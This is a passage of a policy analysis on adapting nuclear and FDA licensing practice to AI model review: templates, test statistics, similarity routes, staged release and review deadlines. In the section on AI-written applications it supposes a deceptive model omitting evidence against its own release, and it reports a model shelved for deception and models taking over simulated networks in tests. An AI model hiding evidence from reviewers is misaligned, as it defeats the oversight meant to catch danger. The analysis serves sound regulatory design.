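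The safety frameworks that large developers must publish under the laws of California, New York and Illinois can also serve as templates, but they cover a whole company. Like California, Illinois requires public reports on new frontier models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois's framework duties begin in January 2028, as do yearly independent audits, which the other two states don't require.

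Lawyers disagree about how standard these requirements are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and effectively a national standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". The main documents are similar enough that a developer could probably reuse most of one framework in all three states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks.

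All of these government templates are much less specific than the Standard Review Plan. They list the subjects to cover, but the developer chooses most of the tests and decides what result is good enough. Two developers could both comply and still submit results that a regulator couldn't compare. A licensing agency would need to add its own acceptance criteria, and could let developers propose alternatives, as the NRC does.

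### From a claim to a decision

Here is how one entry might look for a model that a developer wants to release to the public. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | With its safeguards off, the model cannot take over a small company's network without human help |
| Test | 60 attempts on simulated networks that the developer has not seen, with good hacking tools and a fixed computing budget |
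| Threshold | No successful takeover |
| Decision if it passes | The developer needs no special safeguards against this kind of attack |
| Decision if it fails | The developer must show that safeguards or limited access control the risk |

The number of attempts matters. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of failing all n of them is

(1 − p)^n

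A model that succeeds one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did on a simulated company network, would have no successes in a ten-attempt test about 35 percent of the time. With 60 attempts, that would happen about 0.2 percent of the time. If a model had no successes in 60 attempts, the regulator could conclude with 95 percent confidence that its success rate on those networks is below 5 percent. The result would be weaker evidence about real networks or attackers with better tools.

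OpenAI probably couldn't have relied on this claim for GPT-6 Astra, because it had early evidence that the model might reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. The application would have had to go straight to the safeguards. A template therefore needs a route for models that don't meet this claim, since otherwise it will only work for models that hardly need a review.

### What the next model can reuse

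Copies of an AI model are identical, so one approval can cover every data center that runs it in the same way, without the study of local geology that a reactor needs. Carrying that approval over to the next model is harder. A reactor applicant can show that a pump or valve is the same as before, but training can change weights throughout a model, and a small change in training can alter its behavior in unexpected ways.

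| Evidence | Use for the next model |
|---|---|
| Description of threats | Reuse, with an update for new kinds of attack |
| Test methods | Reuse until models outgrow them |
| Security of weights and plans for incidents | Reuse if the company's practices are unchanged |
| Safeguards, such as classifiers | Reuse the design, but attack it again with the new model |
| Results on capability and behavior | Redo, though a very similar model might need fewer tests |

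So a template for AI would mostly save the work of agreeing on arguments and methods, and would reduce testing much less. Suppose only 30 percent of a review carries over, and confirming that part takes a tenth of the original effort. Each later review would then need 73 percent of the original hours. For 24 reviews a year that would otherwise take 16,500 hours each, this would reduce the staff needed from about 270 to 200.

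The wait might not shrink by as much. White and Ponangi warn that a faster safety review won't speed up a reactor license if the environmental review takes as long as before. Similarly, if one set of hacking tests takes three weeks, better paperwork can't bring the whole review below three weeks. But developers who know the required tests in advance can run many of them before they apply.

### Form-filling and tests that age

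A complete safety case can still be wrong. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the plane's safety case had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI developer could make the same mistake by passing every listed test without asking what the list leaves out. Reviewers could make it too, especially if their managers judge them by how many applications they finish.

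One partial remedy is to require answers that applicants can't copy from a template. The regulator could have someone outside the project write the strongest reason to think the model is unsafe, and could reserve some review time for tests of its own choosing. Both would make reviews slower and less predictable, which would offset some of the time saved by the template.

Fixed tests also go out of date. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, appeared in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026. That was 14 months later, as long as the NRC took to review Clinch River.

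How this affects a license depends on the purpose of the test. A mathematics test that every leading model passes no longer shows which one is better, but passing a hacking test still rules out the claim that a model can't hack. A test that looks hard but no longer resembles what attackers do can mislead the regulator, because a model could fail it and still be dangerous.

The NRC's methods for updating its Standard Review Plan would be far too slow for AI. The agency revised the whole plan in 1981 and not again until 2007. Even its rule of using the version from six months earlier would be a problem, because AI time horizons roughly triple in six months at the current pace. An AI regulator could keep the claims in its template fixed and replace the tests every few months. It would also have to keep some tests secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

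### AI tools that write and check applications

AI can already draft license documents quickly. In a trial the Energy Department announced in 2026, a tool from the company Everstar wrote a 208-page chapter of a reactor application in about a day. A human team would typically take four to six weeks, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). An expert who read the chapter judged it comparable to a normal first draft.

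The tool had trouble telling a safety limit from an operating range. This error is serious because a plant normally runs within its operating range but must never exceed its safety limit. The chapter also had gaps where the preliminary documents behind it were incomplete. The comparison covers only drafting, so the real saving depends on how long experts need to check and correct the draft.

A project at Argonne National Laboratory aims to speed up the exchange of questions and answers between the NRC and applicants. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, reports that 95 percent of the exchanges in over 1,200 documents raised no issue that blocked a review. AI agents would handle those exchanges, and people would handle the rest. Dave estimates that this would cut review time by 65 percent and labor by up to 77 percent.

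Those estimates are hard to interpret. Dave also compares a projected 15 months and $28 million with seven years and $500 million for NuScale's first design. Cutting seven years by 65 percent would leave 29 months, not 15. The same cut would reduce NuScale's 42-month technical review to about 15 months, so the projection may be based on that review alone. A 77 percent saving on $500 million would leave $115 million, about four times the projected cost. The slides don't show the calculations, and a projection is weaker evidence than a completed review.

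Guerra and Khlaaf object to generating license documents with AI at all. They argue that writing a safety case is meant to make the people responsible for a plant understand its dangers, and that a company that automates the writing may lose that understanding. They also warn of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over other information. Checking the output carefully could take longer than writing the document by hand. They cite a NASA review that found no good evidence that language models can write sound safety arguments.

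Some of their evidence is out of date. Their accuracy figures include results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and they rely on a study in which early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers by 19 percent. Current models are much better. But automation bias could get worse as the tools improve, because a reviewer who has found no mistakes in 200 pages is likely to read the next page less carefully.

Using AI to check documents carries less risk than using it to write them, as long as people still do the full review. Finan recommends tools that flag legal and technical problems early. A false alarm would waste some time, and staff could still catch a problem the tool missed.

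AI developers would have a further conflict of interest if they used their own models to write safety cases, because a deceptive model might leave out evidence against its own release. The regulator would need the original test records, and could require a named employee to defend the main claims in person without the model's help.

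## Faster routes for some applications

Even with a standard template, every applicant goes through the whole review. An expedited pathway lets applicants who meet certain conditions skip part of it, or start using the product before the review ends. The NRC opened one for reactors in late 2026 and plans to finish another in early 2027. The FDA has used similar pathways for medical devices and drugs for decades, so there is more evidence about their results.

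### Relying on another agency's tests

Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to create a quick route to approval for reactor designs that the Energy Department or the Defense Department had already tested and found to work safely. The NRC was to review only new risks, not those the other department had already addressed. The NRC finalized the rule on October 22, according to Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026). It took effect on November 25, according to Morgan Lewis.

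To qualify, a design needs an authorization from one of the two departments and tests showing that it can function safely. The applicant can then cite the authorization as evidence that the reactor's safety features work. But the applicant must still show how the authorization satisfies NRC rules and address any change in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions. The rule is therefore more cautious than the order. It changes what can count as evidence, so the time it saves will depend on how much of that evidence NRC staff accept.

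*Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing* (Camacho, 2025) reported that the NRC and the Energy Department signed an agreement in October 2025 under which NRC reviews of department-approved reactors will focus only on new risks. Some scientists and former regulators warned that this could endanger public health.

This route fails if the first agency's standards were too low. NPR (2026) found that the Energy Department had been rewriting its safety orders for a pilot program of experimental reactors. According to *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (Lyman, 2026), the department cut hundreds of pages of detailed requirements and left much to the companies' discretion. The reactors in that program are obvious candidates for the new route. The department said that four designs had passed a preliminary safety analysis and were on track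 to sustain a chain reaction by July 4, 2026. Sustaining a chain reaction proves that a reactor can start, but it is weak evidence of how a commercial version would hold up over 40 years.

*Comments by Beyond Nuclear, Inc., Nuclear Information and Resource Service* (2026) argued that the proposed rule illegally changed the safety standard for these reactors. The final text weakens that objection, since applicants must still meet the NRC's own regulations. A more serious worry is that NRC staff may not feel free to disagree with the Energy Department. ProPublica obtained records of a meeting at which a lawyer who later became the department's chief counsel for nuclear policy said, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." It also counted 443 departures from the NRC and 57 arrivals between January 2025 and February 2026.

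An AI regulator could rely on CAISI's or the UK AI Security Institute's tests in the same way. It would have to check that the tests used the same version of the model as the application, with the same tools and safeguards. OpenAI, for example, changed GPT-6.2 Astra while SecureBio was still testing it.

### Approving many small reactors at once

Some companies want to build reactors small enough to make in a factory, and the NRC could not review each one separately. White and Ponangi calculate that adding 5 gigawatts of capacity a year would take about 15 reactors of TerraPower's size or 334 of the 15-megawatt reactors designed by the start-up Oklo. The NRC and its predecessor issued 141 operating and combined licenses in 70 years. If 334 applications arrived each year and each review took 18 months, about 500 would be under review at once.

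The NRC's proposed solution is a new set of regulations called Part 57. *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026) lists two entry criteria. First, a broad range of accidents must not expose anyone outside the plant's controlled area to more than 1 rem of radiation, roughly the dose from an abdominal CT scan. Second, the reactor must contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium, though its power would not be limited. The design would also need certain safety features, such as a way to remove heat after shutdown without pumps.

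Under the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, a company that qualified would file one application for both construction and operation, including the final design. The public would have one opportunity to request a contested hearing, and the advisory committee would review the application once. One application could cover many identical reactors at many sites. Questions settled in the first approval would stay settled for later, similar applications, which the NRC calls "generic finality". Some projects could also skip the more extensive environmental reviews.

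The NRC (2026) projects that permits and licenses could take 6 to 12 months under Part 57, but it has no completed reviews to support that yet. As of September 1, the agency planned to publish the final rule on January 26, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

The main danger is that a mistake in the first review would carry over to every copy. The attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia raised a version of this problem in *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026). They pointed out that many of the designs are untested and applicants could choose their own definitions, design standards and quality-assurance programs. Generic finality would protect those choices from later challenge. They argued that if the NRC doesn't yet know enough to write specific criteria for each type of reactor, it should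 slow down. The NRC's answer is presumably the entry criteria, which limit how much harm an accident could do even if the review missed something.

A reactor's fuel limit stays the same after approval, but a limit like that is harder to set for AI because a model can become more dangerous when someone connects it to better tools. A regulator could still open a quick route to models too weak to cause serious harm even with their safeguards off, and let one application cover hundreds of versions that businesses have customized. It would need to retest the route's entry criteria regularly.

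### Similarity to an approved product

The FDA's 510(k) route lets a company sell a medical device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If it works differently, the differences must raise no new kinds of safety question, and the company must provide data showing that the device is at least as safe and effective. Companies use this route for roughly 3,000 devices a year, mostly of moderate risk, and usually skip the clinical trials that the FDA demands for the riskiest devices.

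When a regulator clears devices because they resemble earlier ones, small differences can add up to a large one. In 2005 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after British data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, traced the implant's claim of equivalence back through 95 earlier devices. The FDA had compared each device in the chain with older ones, but nobody had shown that the final combination was safe in patients.

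In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended replacing the route. It said similarity to a predicate is not evidence of safety if the FDA never properly assessed the predicate. The FDA kept the route, and most devices cleared this way never have a serious recall. The fairly narrow lesson for other regulators is that they should compare each new product with one that has had a full review and still has a good record.

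More encouragingly, the NRC reviewed Hermes 2, Kairos Power's second test reactor, in ten months. NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* reports that the agency had planned on 14 months and had needed 18 for the first Hermes, and it credits part of the saving to reusing environmental findings. The NRC had recently completed a full review of the first reactor, so its staff knew exactly what they were comparing the second one with.

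### Is the next AI model similar enough?

Some AI rules already contain a similarity route. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lets developers do less testing of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have been through the full risk assessment. The new one must score no higher on quick tests of dangerous capabilities, and the developer must know of no difference in its design, behavior or safeguards that would increase the risk. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy instead called for a comprehensive assessment once a model had four times the effective computation of the last one assessed, or after six months of improvements to an existing model.

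A rule based on test results is better than one based on the calendar or the model's name, because a single release can greatly change what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run. The institute ran the tests with the Astra models' safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

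OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only about two months after GPT-5.6. A regulator that treated GPT-6 Astra as a routine successor would have missed this change. The same result would support treating GPT-6.2 as similar to GPT-6, but only for hacking. OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra between those two models and shelved it because of deception. A similarity test has to cover every risk that the full review covers, or a model could pass despite differing from its predecessor on a risk the test leaves out.

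Small updates can also add up to a large change that escapes full review. Suppose a rule lets a model skip full review if it is no more than 10 percent more capable than its predecessor. After ten such updates, it could be about 2.6 times (1.1^10) as capable as the last fully reviewed model. Comparing each update with that model, instead of the previous update, would prevent this. For software that uses AI, the FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a plan describing future changes and how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. This suits routine retraining better than a new generation of models, whose abilities the developer may not be able to predict.

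### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, as with a provisional approval, selected users get the model while the review continues. The model still goes through every test. GPT-5.6's 13-day preview is one example, and the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 comes before a similar stage. The developer should be able to identify these users and cut off their access. Preferably, they should also have a good reason to need the model early, such as defending hospitals against hackers.

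The NRC has proposed something that looks similar for reactors. Its July overhaul would allow certain early work on a site once the agency has accepted an application for review (NRC (2026)). Part 57 would go further for designs already approved, but the company would build at its own risk and could bring no nuclear material to the site. If the NRC then refused the license, the company would lose money but nobody would have been exposed to radiation, whereas early AI users get access to the model that might be dangerous.

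The risk therefore depends on the number of users. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting a criminal use its access during the review, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with 100 users and 63 percent with 1,000. A small group is safer but less informative, because careful professionals may never try things that millions of ordinary users will.

Provisional approval can also last much longer than intended. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker run another trial to confirm that it worked. The trial failed in 2019, but the FDA didn't withdraw the drug until 2023. An AI developer earning money from early users would have little reason to hurry the final tests, and those users would object to losing the model. It would help if access ended on a fixed date unless the regulator renewed the approval.

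### When the review clock runs out

A 90-day deadline can mean a much longer wait, depending on when the clock starts and what stops it. The FDA's goal for most 510(k) applications is 90 days, but the clock stops while a company answers a request for more information, which can take up to 180 days. A company could therefore wait 270 days even though the FDA met its goal. Executive Order 14300 calls for stricter deadlines at the NRC, with the clock stopping only when the applicant is at fault.

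The rules must also settle what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. Under US law from 1938 to 1962, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA acted. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, doubted the evidence for a sedative called thalidomide. She kept it off the market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Congress then required the FDA to approve each new drug before sale.

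English planning law comes close to automatic refusal. If a council doesn't decide on a building application in time, usually eight weeks, the applicant can appeal as if the council had refused. When US regulators miss a deadline on a new drug or reactor, the review continues. If the NRC misses its deadline, it may have to stop charging fees, but the applicant doesn't get a license, and the White House order creates no right to sue.

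| After the deadline | Who gains from delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | The applicant | An overloaded regulator lets unreviewed models through |
| Automatic refusal | Rivals and opponents of the release | The regulator can refuse without giving reasons |
| Continued review | Rivals whose models are already on sale | The wait has no definite end |

Automatic approval would be risky for leading AI models. If a regulator handled 24 models a year and met its deadline 90 percent of the time, two or three a year would go on sale without a finished review. These would probably include some of the hardest cases, since those take longest to review. Developers would also have a reason to submit long, confusing applications. Continued review avoids these problems, but the applicant bears the whole burden of the regulator's delays. Staged release could reduce that burden by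 letting selected users keep using the model until the decision.

### What deadlines did to drug reviews

A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees in exchange for meeting review deadlines. The FDA aimed to review 90 percent of standard drug applications within 12 months at first, and later within 10. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The deadlines don't explain the whole drop, because the fees also paid for hundreds of new reviewers and approval times had already begun to fall.

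The FDA also started to approve many drugs just before their review deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. Few drugs are withdrawn, so this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the data.

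A later study, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017), found a smaller effect. It followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a safety alert. Such problems were 1.9 times as frequent for products approved within 60 days of the deadline, but less than half as frequent for products reviewed in under 200 days.

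So a short review isn't necessarily careless. The FDA may finish quickly when the evidence is clear and use all the available time when it isn't, in which case the drugs approved near a deadline would be riskier anyway. Reviewers may also stop asking questions too soon when a deadline is approaching. These studies can't fully separate the two explanations.

Faster drug approval had large benefits too. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that getting drugs to patients sooner saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most 56,000. A regulator could keep most of that benefit and reduce the rush to meet the deadline by allowing one short extension for a named unresolved question. For a 30-day AI review, a two-week extension would be enough for another narrow round of tests.

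### An illustration with three releases

Suppose a developer has one fully reviewed model on sale and is preparing three more releases. The first is a minor update that writes shorter answers. The second is a new generation, better at most tasks but below every danger threshold. The third can break into well-defended company networks without help.

| Release | Main check | Time to general release | Early access | If the deadline passes |
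|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor update | Comparison with the last fully reviewed model | 5 days | None | Automatic approval |
| New generation | New tests for every major risk | 4 weeks | Selected customers after 2 weeks | Review and limited access continue |
| Model above a danger threshold | Full review of the model, safeguards and security | 4 months | Vetted defenders after 1 month | Refusal, with a right to appeal |

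The developer proposes a route, and the regulator checks that choice with a few tests of its own. If an update the developer classed as minor is noticeably better at hacking than the last reviewed model, it moves to the four-week route. Automatic approval is tolerable only because a comparison has already shown that little has changed.

If the developer makes 12 minor updates in a year, releases three new generations and crosses a threshold once, its average wait is 16.5 days. That average understates the effect of the delay, because the four-month wait falls on the most capable model and is about one and a half times the 77 days between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Once a developer's best model crosses a threshold, its successors probably will too. If all four major releases needed four months, the average would double to about 34 days, and customers would always get the models they want most four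 months late.

OpenAI may already be in that position, given its August warning about GPT-6 Astra. The slow route would therefore need its own shortcut. After the first four-month review, the regulator could reuse its findings on security and safeguard design, and spend six weeks trying to break those safeguards on each new model. The average wait would then be about 19 days, with one four-month delay instead of four.
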